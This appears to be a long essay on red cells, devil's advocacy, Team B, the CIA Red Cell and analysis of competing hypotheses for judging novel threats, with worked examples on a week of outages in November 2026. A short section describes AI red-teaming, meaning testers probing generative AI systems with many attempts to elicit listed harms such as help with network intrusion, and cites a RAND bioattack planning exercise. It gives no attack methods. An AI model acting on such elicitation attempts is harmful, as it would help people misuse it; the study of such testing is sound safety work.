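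### Producing scenarios

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines a red cell as a team that adopts the viewpoint or persona of an adversary or another important party. It reserves "red team" for a group that challenges an organisation's own plans and assumptions. To play a criminal gang, members of a red cell learn how such gangs work, what they can afford and what they fear. They ask themselves questions in the first person, such as "How would I get paid without anyone tracing me?", and draft documents the gang might write, such as a plan or a list of targets.

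High-impact/low-probability analysis starts with an outcome that analysts consider unlikely but very damaging. They define the outcome precisely and describe one or more routes to it from the present. For each route, they look for triggers that would make the outcome more likely, such as a sudden bankruptcy or the death of a leader. They then list indicators, which are observable signs that events have begun to follow the route, and anything that might divert events from it.

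In "what if" analysis, analysts assume that an event has happened, instead of debating whether it could, and work backwards to its causes. For example, they might assume that an AI-driven panic closed four large banks last March. Depositors must then have believed something false when they withdrew their money, so a false story must have reached them through a channel they trusted, and the banks must have failed to correct it in time. The analysts continue until they reach conditions that exist today, and they too finish with a list of indicators.

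The CIA's guide classes both methods as contrarian, since analysts usually use them to challenge a consensus that the event won't happen. But each produces a written scenario with signs to watch for, which a catalogue needs.

Some evidence suggests that assuming an event helps people explain it. In *Back to the Future* (1989), the psychologists Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events that were either certain or merely possible. People gave more reasons for the certain ones, though the extra reasons weren't necessarily good. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference, so a "what if" exercise probably helps because people treat the event as certain, not because they look back on it.

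### Israel's permanent dissenters

After the 1973 war, Israel's Military Intelligence set up a small unit, known as Ipcha Mistabra (Aramaic for roughly "on the contrary"), to argue against its own assessments. In *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, wrote that the unit's staff were experienced officers whom the other analysts respected, and that their papers went directly to the head of Military Intelligence and to all the main decision-makers. Besides challenging judgments, the unit wrote scenarios of sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment considered unlikely.

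Bar (2024), in *7 October*, writes that the army had reduced the number of officers in the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit and the rank of its commander, and that the unit had lost its relevance by October 2023. Its head still had access to leaders, and twice wrote to all the senior leaders in late September to warn that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, according to a Channel 12 report in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. If Bar is right, the unit could still send its warnings to leaders, but it had lost much of the standing that had made people take it seriously.

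### The American office that nobody built

American analysts had also failed to predict the 1973 war. William Colby, the new director of central intelligence, told Henry Kissinger that the agencies must build an "automatic challenge" to consensus into their work. In their first recommendations, his staff predicted that everyone would want such a mechanism but disagree about the details.

Colby's staff tried devil's advocates three times and spent most of 1974 studying how to make the role permanent. They interviewed current and former managers, most of whom opposed it. Some said that role-playing drives people to increasingly extreme positions because everyone knows it is an act. One asked what policymakers were meant to do with a second answer that the analysts had no reason to think correct. George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for the agencies' joint estimates, granted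 that majorities are sometimes wrong but said it was rash to assume they always are.

Richard Shryock, whose division had carried out the study, wanted a more modest version. He thought the challenger should remind analysts of what they might have overlooked, not send policymakers a rival answer. The challenger would not need to know more than the analysts, and would help by not sharing their preconceptions and not reading all of the day's intelligence.

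The options ranged from a single temporary challenger to an office as large as Carver's. According to the study, managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to have any effect. In February 1975 Colby received a compromise proposal under which Carver would appoint a devil's advocate for unusually important or controversial papers. Carver would have decided when his own officers' work needed challenging. Colby seems never to have acted on the proposal.

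### Team B in 1976

The next challenge came from a board outside the agencies that advised President Gerald Ford on intelligence. It asked for a competing analysis of Soviet nuclear forces. Colby put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed. Outside experts formed three "B" teams and received the same secret material as the CIA's analysts. The teams on missile accuracy and air defence worked constructively and without publicity. The third team, which studied Soviet aims under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, wrote a long attack on the CIA's analysts that was quickly leaked.

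Pipes's team was independent of the CIA but not of the people who had asked for the exercise. *Red Team*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion with the researcher Micah Zenko, traces the exercise to hardliners in the Ford administration who didn't believe the CIA's conclusions. The advisory board also helped choose the team's members. Anne Hessing Cahn's *Team B* (1993) describes how the team looked for evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, found none, and took this as a sign that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret. Analysts of Iraq's weapons used the same reasoning in 2002.

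The Robb-Silberman commission, which examined the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, wanted more contrarian analysis but warned against repeating the flaw of Team B, whose members could only take a harder line on the Soviet Union. People who challenge a threat catalogue should therefore be as free to argue that a listed threat is unfounded as to propose a new one.

### The CIA Red Cell

George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, set up the Red Cell within days of September 11. Zenko told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that it began with six or seven people, deliberately including no experts on terrorism. He believes experts are the least likely to see another way of framing their subject. Tenet told the members to annoy senior officials. Clement writes in an account of intelligence reform published by the CIA that the cell later expanded to cover most regions and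 subjects, and that analysts from other agencies have served in it.

A typical Red Cell paper is short and speculative. In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, the Red Cell considered what might happen if Saddam Hussein accepted exile. In a 2010 paper that WikiLeaks published, the cell considered what would follow if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism.

The Red Cell's staff have tried to time their papers to the president's schedule, because officials do not read about problems they aren't currently worrying about. This gets the papers read, but it also draws the cell towards subjects that already have the president's attention, when finding missed threats requires looking at subjects that don't. Richard Haass, who interviewed Zenko, suspected that calling a group a red team makes it easy to dismiss as a bunch of gadflies. Zenko agreed that officials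 had grown used to the Red Cell and now expected it to think differently.

The Red Cell already existed when American agencies misjudged Iraq in 2002. The US Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that analysts were so sure Iraq had active weapons programmes that the agencies did not use red teams or devil's advocacy to test the belief. People are least likely to ask for a challenge when they feel certain, so a catalogue's keeper could schedule challenges in advance, starting with the judgments that nobody disputes.

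In 2007, after Israel reported that Syria was building a nuclear reactor, the CIA gave the data to "dedicated contrarians" and told them to explain the building some other way. Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* quotes this account from Michael Hayden, the CIA's director at the time. International inspectors later concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. The contrarians were still useful, because a judgment deserves more confidence after capable people have tried hard to disprove it.

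### Correct findings that changed little

In 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration formed a red team of six or seven security specialists. They repeatedly smuggled weapons and explosives past airport screeners and reported each weakness, but Zenko says the agency did little to make the airlines improve. The team found that screening was poor, which made many plots easier, but it did not discover the September 11 plot.

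Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, had a more dramatic success in Millennium Challenge, a large American military exercise in 2002. Playing the commander of a Middle Eastern enemy, he used motorcycle couriers to avoid electronic eavesdropping and attacked with missiles and small boats, sinking much of the simulated American fleet, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted his later moves. Defenders of that decision said that the simulation had left the fleet unrealistically exposed and that thousands of troops were waiting to train. Role-play had produced an attack that the other side was not ready for, but the organisers had a reason to discount it because the setting was artificial.

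People sometimes accept a red team's challenge and still do nothing about it. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, recalls serving on the red team of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. In 2013 the command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and that President Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon fall. The red team doubted both assumptions. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. The planners had acknowledged the alternatives, but they had no procedure for writing a contingency plan without an explicit order and no duty to show the alternatives to commanders. Gerber, a member of the team, chose these examples, so we can't tell from them how often the team was wrong.

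The US Army closed its school for red teams in 2021. According to Gerber, many commands kept the red cells that play the enemy but disbanded the teams that questioned the commands' own plans. Gerber wants planners to record their reasons whenever they set aside a red team's finding.

### Experiments on real and assigned dissent

Nobody can rerun the events of 1973 or 1976 with different assumptions or people, so psychologists have studied dissent in the laboratory. In *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments done up to then. Participants were typically given a business problem to solve and an expert's recommendation. Some also received a critique of the recommendation (devil's advocacy), while others received a full counter-plan built on opposite assumptions, which is closer to Team A/Team B. Participants with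 the critique did better than those with only the expert's advice, but the results for the counter-plan were less clear.

So a prepared critique beats no critique. Charlan Nemeth and two co-authors tested whether the critic's sincerity also matters. One of their earlier studies had suggested that a devil's advocate mainly leads people to think of more arguments for what they already believe. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a real dissenter with three kinds of advocate. Participants knew that the first advocate agreed with the position they had to argue and that the second disagreed, but did not know what the third thought. The real dissenter led to more and better solutions than any of the three. Since even an advocate known to believe the case did worse, the assigned role itself may make people discount what they hear.

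Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey found a similar pattern in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone favoured the same option at the start, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind also had a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how strongly each group preferred information that supported its favoured option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did.

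Two of the same researchers studied the question again in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009). Escalation of commitment is the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or invest more in it. Participants first stated how they would divide money between two alternatives, and the researchers used the answers to form groups of three with matching or mixed opinions. The groups then made several decisions in a row. Escalation fell in the mixed groups that had a devil's advocate.

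The assigned role thus seems to work best when it gives time and attention to an existing disagreement. When everyone agrees, it may do harm. Artner and colleagues cite studies in which devil's advocacy made people more confident in the view it was supposed to test. A company that wants to challenge its catalogue should first look for employees who already think it is wrong, and assign the role to someone else only if there are none.

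### Why no experiment has counted the threats found

These experiments scored solutions, searches for information and investments. Researchers can score these within hours because they set the task and know what a good answer looks like. They have no known correct answers for rare threats, so if one group lists a financial crisis caused by AI and another leaves it out, nobody can say which did better.

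The alternative is to wait and see which organisations are surprised, but that would take far too long. Suppose an agency suffers one major surprise every 20 years on average, and a red cell would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to observe about 68 surprises in total, which would take about 900 agency-years with red cells and another 900 without. Ninety agencies of each kind could provide that much data in a decade, if that many existed and they differed in no other way.

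Breadth is easier to measure. Artner and colleagues compared a small sample of American intelligence publications and found that those using structured techniques generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes. This is close to what someone cataloguing risks wants, but analysts who choose to use the techniques may already be more open-minded, and some of the additional outcomes may be impossible. They also found that none of the intelligence agencies routinely measured whether the techniques improved its work.

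### Playing out AI crises

Researchers have adapted these methods to AI, mostly as tabletop exercises in which people take roles and respond to an unfolding crisis. One of the longest-running is Intelligence Rising, whose players act as governments and technology companies developing ever more powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games held over four years. Recurring themes were that races between the players were destabilising, cybersecurity was often crucial, and international agreements were hard to keep robust.

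A problem that many groups reach independently may deserve a place in a catalogue, but the groups that played Intelligence Rising were not fully independent. They played under similar rules with a small set of facilitators, and the lessons come from those facilitators' own experience. The game is also about a race, so it will tend to produce the dangers of racing. It is probably better at making officials think through a known danger than at finding an unknown one.

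Role-play can also test a single misuse scenario in more depth. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND had small teams of researchers play the part of people planning a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts rated how workable the plans were, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups' ratings.

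The threat was already well known, so this red cell exercise did not discover it. The exercise gave evidence only about whether AI improved the planning step, and that evidence soon became outdated. It used models from 2023, and by 2025 several companies could no longer rule out that their newer models would help novices in this area.

### Language models as authors and critics

A language model can write threat scenarios much faster than a red cell can. Zijie Wang and colleagues built Farsight (2024), a tool that uses a language model to show designers of AI applications what harms their applications might cause. In a study with 42 such designers, users of the tool became better at identifying harms on their own afterwards and thought more about people other than an application's direct users. The model's suggestions seem to have helped designers think of harms themselves, whatever the merit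 of each suggestion.

A bigger problem is that different language models tend to give similar answers to open-ended requests. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the answers fell into two clusters, the larger describing time as a river and the smaller as a weaver. A cataloguer who consults several models may therefore mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

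In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a model propose research projects and found similar repetition. Only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas were distinct. Expert reviewers still rated the model's best ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas, though perhaps slightly less feasible.

For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers recruited 43 experts, who each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either a person or the model. Reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the model's ideas dropped much further after execution than scores for the human ones, and the model's earlier advantage disappeared. Although research projects differ from threats, this result is worrying for people who catalogue threats. They can't carry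 out a catastrophe to test an idea, so they have to judge it at the stage where the model's ideas looked better than they were.

Models have also had trouble playing an adversary. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' but differed on particular actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what it did, so a red cell that behaved this way would be of little use.

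The models have done somewhat better as critics. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues had groups make predictions using an AI system's recommendations. A language model that argued against those recommendations showed some promise in helping groups judge when to rely on them. Human devil's advocates are less effective because their colleagues know they are acting. A model might avoid this problem or make it worse, since nobody expects it to have a sincere opinion. Most of these studies used models that are now at least two years old, and newer ones may be more varied and better at playing a role.

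### How AI red-teaming differs

AI red-teaming means attacking or probing an AI system to find harmful behaviour. It is usually narrower than a red cell's work. The testers typically start with a list of harms, such as help with breaking into computer networks, and try many ways of getting the system to produce them. They can tell whether an attack has worked, as the aviation team could with its smuggled weapons. A red cell would ask who might want to use the same system, against whom, and for what purposes that aren't on the list. OpenAI's 2023 request for examples of possible catastrophic misuses was closer to a red cell's work.

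Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft argue in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that red-teamers should also explore unfamiliar harms, because fixed benchmarks measure only harms that people have already defined. Whether they can depends on how much time and freedom they get. If they spend all their time testing for known harms, a system that passes every test may still be dangerous in a way that nobody asked them to look for.

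## Can analysis of competing hypotheses judge a novel threat fairly?

A red cell can propose a threat, but someone else usually has to judge whether it is real. Many intelligence services teach their analysts to do this with analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a method that CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed and explained in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts score each piece of evidence against every hypothesis and prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

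Heuer thought most analysts picked the answer that seemed most likely, checked whether the evidence supported it, and stopped if it did, often without noticing that the same evidence supported other answers too. A novel threat does badly under this habit because it is seldom anyone's first answer. ACH, which Heuer designed to break the habit, makes analysts consider the novel threat alongside the familiar explanations, but they still have to weigh it properly.

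### The eight steps

1. List the hypotheses worth considering, preferably in a group of people with different backgrounds.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions, and anything that ought to be visible but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and rate how consistent it is with each hypothesis.
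4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Work down the columns and try to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the likeliest.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence, and what would follow if they were wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the winner.
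8. Say in advance which future events would suggest that the conclusion is wrong.

Heuer calls evidence "diagnostic" if it helps to tell the hypotheses apart. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have. Analysts who fill in the matrix often discover that most of the support for their favourite hypothesis also fits the others.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) protects novel threats at the first step, because analysts are supposed to keep a hypothesis until they have positive evidence that it is wrong. A lack of evidence in its favour isn't enough to drop it. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, American intelligence had reported no indication that it would do so soon. Heuer argues that ACH would have led analysts to consider that India was preparing a test in secret. They would then have had to ask whether they could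 expect to see secret preparations.

The answer to that question shows only whether missing evidence counts against a hypothesis. If inspectors would find nothing whether Iraq had hidden its weapons or destroyed them, finding nothing should leave analysts as sure as they were before. To know how sure that was, they need a starting estimate, and none of the eight steps includes making one.

### Only the minuses count

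In the version of ACH that analysts now learn, they rate each piece of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to 2 (highly consistent). They then add up only the negative numbers. Suppose that five pieces of evidence get these ratings:

- Hypothesis A: 2, 2, 2, 2, −2
- Hypothesis B: 0, 0, 1, 0, −1

Hypothesis A scores −2 and hypothesis B scores −1, so B ranks higher, even though four of the five pieces of evidence strongly support A, while B explains almost nothing. A single contradiction can refute a hypothesis only if the hypothesis rules out what happened, and a rating of "highly inconsistent" is a weaker claim.

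Heuer discounts the positive ratings because anyone can list plenty of evidence that fits a reasonable hypothesis. The idea comes from the philosophy of science, where one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans proves it. Hypotheses about threats are rarely universal claims like this. "Hamas is planning an invasion" is a claim about one group at one time, and it is hard to think of any single observation that would have refuted it.

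The scores also depend on how readily an analyst uses −2. Suppose two analysts agree that five pieces of evidence count mildly against hypothesis A and that three count more strongly against hypothesis B. Both score A at −5. One analyst gives each of the three stronger pieces −2, so B scores −6 and the analyst prefers A. The other saves −2 for extreme cases and gives each piece −1, so B scores −3 and that analyst prefers B.

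For novel threats, the more serious problem is that a vague hypothesis gathers few minuses. Suppose ten different things might happen next. A precise hypothesis gives one of them an 80% chance, and a vague one gives each of them 10%. If the predicted event happens, the precise hypothesis should gain a lot of credit, because it made that event eight times as likely as the vague one did. Under the ACH rule neither hypothesis gets a minus, so they tie. If something else happens, the precise hypothesis gets a minus and the vague one probably gets a 0, because the event doesn't contradict it. The vague hypothesis therefore almost never does worse than the precise one. A hypothesis like "An AI system will somehow cause a disaster in the financial system" would score very well under this rule.

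By contrast, ACH undervalues a detailed and well-supported novel threat. The best evidence for Jericho Wall, Hamas's plan to invade Israel, was the rehearsal that matched it in July 2023. An analyst using ACH would have given the rehearsal a 2, which adds nothing to the score. It could have earned a minus for the rival hypothesis that Israel had deterred Hamas, but many officers would have rated it 0 because armies rehearse plans they never use. Hamas's restraint in two recent rounds of fighting would have earned the invasion hypothesis a minus. So the scores might well have supported the colonel who called the scenario imaginative.

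### Seven outages in a week

A recent case illustrates the rule. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes seven large technology failures between 11 and 17 November 2026. Microsoft's email and other workplace tools failed first. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network led to the longest nationwide halt to flights in 25 years. United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had trouble on the 16th, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) on the 17th.

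Some people suspected an attack, but AI could also have been involved in a less dramatic way. AI tools had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and organisations were hurrying to install fixes, which can themselves break things. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said this had happened at the NSA.

The matrix compares three hypotheses, each meant to explain most of the outages: a coordinated attack using AI, a coincidence of unrelated faults, and hurried patching of flaws that AI had found. The evidence is what was public by about 19 November, and the ratings are only illustrative.

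| Evidence | AI-enabled attack | Coincidence | Hurried patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven large outages in seven days | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| The government and the companies report no sign of an attack or a link | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Most of the stated causes are ordinary faults of different kinds | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Clayton blames the NSA outage on patching | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Sum of the negative ratings** | **−2** | **−3** | **−2** |

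The third row includes a defect in a network fix that Microsoft had begun installing in the summer, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase, an internal update at Apple and a faulty router at the aviation agency. *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (Boggs, 2026) reports that officials had identified the router by 14 November. The matrix omits the conspiracy theories on social media because people would have spread them whatever the cause, and analysts should delete such evidence in step 4.

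The attack ties for first place with hurried patching, and coincidence comes last. A small change in wording puts the attack alone in first place. If the first hypothesis includes the attackers disguising their work as ordinary faults, the lack of any sign of an attack no longer counts against it. Its score rises to −1, although nobody has learned anything new about the outages.

### The same evidence with base rates

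The matrix leaves out how often each kind of event happens. Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising probabilities in the light of evidence, includes it. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chances of two hypotheses:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of seeing the evidence if the first hypothesis is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the second is true)

The starting odds come from the base rate, which is how often a given kind of event occurs in general. Suppose that among 1,001 weeks like these, one has a coordinated attack of this kind, 100 have a wave of disruptive patching and 900 have neither. The other percentages below are the chances of seeing each piece of evidence under each hypothesis. All these numbers are invented, but the percentages roughly follow the ratings in the matrix.

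| | AI-enabled attack | Coincidence | Hurried patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks out of 1,001 | 1 | 900 | 100 |
| Seven large outages in seven days | 60% | 2% | 20% |
| No reported sign of an attack or a link | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Mostly ordinary faults of different kinds | 40% | 90% | 20% |
| Clayton blames patching at the NSA | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| **Probability after the evidence** | **0.1%** | **43%** | **57%** |
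| **The same, if all three start out equally likely** | **19%** | **6%** | **75%** |

The odds of an attack against a coincidence are

1/900 × 60/2 × 20/90 × 40/90 × 10/10 ≈ 1/304.

The combined evidence favours an attack over a coincidence by about three to one, so the matrix correctly ranked the attack higher on the evidence alone. But attacks of this kind are 900 times rarer to begin with, so coincidence remains far more likely. The last row of the table leaves out the base rates, and coincidence falls to last place there, as it did in the matrix.

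If we assume the attackers hid their traces, the chance of seeing no sign of an attack might rise from 20% to 80%. A coincidence would still be about 76 times as likely as such an attack. The gap should be even larger, because only some attackers could hide so well, so this more specific hypothesis should start with a lower base rate.

Nobody knows the true base rate of such attacks, but for an attack to be as likely as a coincidence, there would have to be about one attack for every three ordinary weeks, and nobody has seen anything like that. The calculation also treats the four pieces of evidence as independent, although a company that blames a software bug is in effect also denying an attack. Removing the third row to correct for this still leaves the odds of an attack against a coincidence at only 1 to 135.

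Relying on base rates can also be unfair to novel threats. Someone who gives an event a starting probability of zero because it has never happened will stay at zero whatever the evidence, since any number multiplied by zero is zero. Statisticians therefore advise giving anything logically possible at least a small starting probability, so that strong evidence can raise it.

Bayes' rule makes it easy to add later findings. On 1 December the head of the aviation agency blamed the halt to flights on a badly installed router combined with a flaw in a fibre-optic line (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). If this finding is twice as likely under coincidence as under hurried patching, coincidence becomes the most likely explanation, at about 60%. There was also a real cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system that month, but Grantham-Philips and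 colleagues could not establish who was responsible. This breach should raise the odds of a coordinated attack only if such breaches are much rarer in ordinary months.

Analysts could get closer to this within ACH. Heuer suggests they may replace the ratings with the probability of seeing each piece of evidence if the hypothesis is true, which is what Bayes' rule needs. A British defence intelligence manual has analysts score the evidence on the same question and add up all the scores, including the high ones. But neither version includes a base rate.

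### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The CIA's guide to structured techniques says that ACH has proved highly effective, but it cites no evidence. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes the most direct test on working analysts. The test randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to two groups. One group had half a day of training in ACH and had to use the method, while the other used whatever approach they liked. Most were fairly new to the job, with an average of 14 months' experience.

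The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They were given the base rates, with the tribes making up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They also had 12 facts about the man, such as which languages he spoke, and knew what percentage of each tribe shared each trait. By Bayes' rule, he most likely belonged to the Conda, the tribe with 30% of the population, with a probability of 46%. The largest tribe came second at 31%.

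Nine of the 25 analysts using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) chose the right tribe, as did eight of the 24 in the control group who gave an answer. In the ACH group, 12% used the base rates, compared with 52% of the control group. Both groups had the same information, so the ACH training may have taught people to overlook base rates that many of them would otherwise have used.

Participants also gave a probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the control group. This is the unpacking effect, the tendency to give an event a higher total probability when it is split into parts. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from an improvement of 2 points to a worsening of 11, which makes a large benefit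 unlikely but doesn't show that ACH made people less accurate.

ACH did help analysts judge which facts were most useful, and 15 of the 25 who used it checked how far their conclusion depended on particular assumptions, compared with one in the control group. But their answers were no better. They may have lost the benefit when they combined the ratings, although only five followed ACH's rule of counting only inconsistent evidence. Most added up the evidence on both sides, which was arguably more sensible.

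### Other tests

Intelligence work rarely involves neat puzzles with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates vaguer evidence. The participants had to decide whether suspects in graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. For each suspect, they had a background check with a conclusion such as "likely" and reports from two informants of varying reliability.

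The participants had said beforehand what probability they attached to each of these descriptions, so the researchers could apply Bayes' rule to each person's own numbers. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75% and the background check suggests that the suspect is a street artist. The odds of a street artist then start at 3 to 1. An informant whom the participant trusts 55% of the time agrees, which raises the odds to about 3.7 to 1. Then an informant trusted 95% of the time says that the suspect is a gang member, and the odds drop to about 1 to 5.

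People using ACH came no closer to these answers than people using no technique. Both groups were far too cautious and stayed near 50%. Each case also had a mirror image, in which equally strong evidence pointed the other way, and the ACH group were slightly less consistent between the two. When they considered a report no better than a coin toss, it still tended to shift their ratings towards its claim, about a third as much as a report they considered certain.

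Karvetski and Mandel summarise two other tests. In one, by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, people acting as analysts gave less coherent probabilities after using ACH. They also tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. This matters for the outages, where several of the statements overlapped. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, or stop people from being swayed by the order in which they received the evidence.

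Analysts may not have much confirmation bias. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) found that most of 62 Dutch military analysts did not show it. In a separate study of 161 university students and staff, the standard ACH matrix did not reduce the bias, but a matrix with the hypotheses down the side and the evidence across the top did. The participants were not doing full ACH, so the study tested only the layout.

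Two researchers who reviewed the literature in 2024 found only six experiments on ACH, described in seven articles. They concluded that the method had little or no overall benefit and might do harm, though parts of it might be useful. They advised intelligence organisations not to make it compulsory. One of the reviewers had helped to run several of the experiments. The results may still be right, but tests by people with no stake in the dispute would be welcome.

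At least one result is more favourable. In a 2000 paper, Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that ACH had a significant advantage, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2006). Relying on that finding alone would be risky, given the later results.

### Averaging several analysts

The experiment with the four tribes also suggests an easier way to improve judgments. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100%. This reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15 and removed nearly all the difference between the ACH group and the control group. When they also averaged the answers of all 50 analysts, the error fell to 9 points.

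Most of the gain from averaging came from the first three people, so even a small company could use averaging for its threat catalogue. Three colleagues could independently estimate the chance of each threat, then average their estimates before discussing them.

Part of the improvement from averaging had little to do with the analysts' knowledge. Averaging random numbers improved accuracy by a similar amount, because averaging removes extreme answers and none of the correct answers in this task was extreme. Averaging would not help in this way for a threat with a true probability of one in 10,000, and a single guess that was far too high could dominate the average. But averaging also put the four tribes in a more accurate order, which it did not do for random numbers, so the analysts' answers contained some shared knowledge.

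### What the defenders say

The analysts with ACH were also no better at ranking the tribes than those without it. This weakens the reply that ACH was never meant to produce precise probabilities and that its score is only a rough ranking. Supporters can base that reply on Heuer, who says that the analyst, not the matrix, must make the decision, and that someone who disagrees with the result should look for what the matrix has left out.

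The better argument for using a matrix is that it leaves an audit trail. When two people disagree about a threat, they can find the row where their ratings differ and argue about that. The matrix also preserves the reasons for dismissing an entry. But an audit trail only helps if it records the real reasoning. In the experiment with the 50 analysts, nine of the 25 who used ACH reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix. All of the untrained analysts whose reasoning could be checked reached conclusions consistent with that reasoning.

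Supporters also value ACH as a shared structure for teams, but the evidence for this benefit is very thin. Dhami and colleagues discuss one study of nine three-person groups of students, all of which used a collaborative version of ACH. Groups whose members held similar beliefs were more biased than groups with mixed beliefs, which agrees with the experiments on real dissent. Because every group used ACH, the study can't show whether the method helped.

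Another objection is that the experiments are too easy, because real evidence is ambiguous and sometimes false, and analysts don't start with a complete list of possible answers. Dhami and colleagues reply that ACH should do better on a simple task than on a messy one, so its failure on the simple task is a bad sign. This reply is persuasive about the scoring rule, which doesn't become more accurate when the inputs get worse, but less so about the earlier steps. Those steps are meant to make sure that people have considered every possibility, and an experiment can hardly show their value if it gives participants the list.

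### Thinking of the hypotheses

In the tribe experiment, all 25 untrained analysts and 23 of the 25 using ACH identified the four hypotheses, which they only had to copy from the page. With a novel threat, the most important question is often whether the list includes the right hypothesis, and no scoring rule can assess a hypothesis that nobody thought of.

Researchers have hardly tested whether analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) helps people produce hypotheses. Dhami and colleagues mention two papers that counted the hypotheses produced by a group of 27 junior engineers. Those using ACH did not consistently do better than those using either of two other techniques. The sample was tiny, the engineers had no experience of intelligence work, and some in the comparison groups may have known ACH and used it anyway.

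A better test would use past cases with a surprising but well-established explanation. Researchers could remove everything that came out after a certain date, ask groups with and without ACH to list possible explanations, and count how often the true one appeared and how many false ones came with it. The cases would have to be obscure enough that no participant remembered the answer. Since the researchers would already know the answers, they wouldn't have to wait for a disaster to check the lists, which is the main difficulty in testing red cells.

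Until someone runs such a test, cataloguers have more reason to use ACH as a set of questions than as a way of ranking threats. The second step is particularly useful for a novel threat, because analysts have to work out what they should be seeing if the threat is real. If those who believe in the threat can't name anything, it may still be possible, but monitoring won't show whether it is getting closer.

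## Does describing a threat in detail make it seem more likely than it is?

Analysts have to describe a threat step by step to work out what they should be seeing if it is real. Each added step makes the scenario less likely, because one more thing has to happen, but readers often find the more detailed version more believable, and the analysts may too.

### The conjunction rule

According to the conjunction rule of probability theory, two things together can never be more probable than either of them alone:

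P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

A and B together can't be more likely than B alone, because B happens whenever both happen and may also happen without A. This is true whether or not the two events are related.

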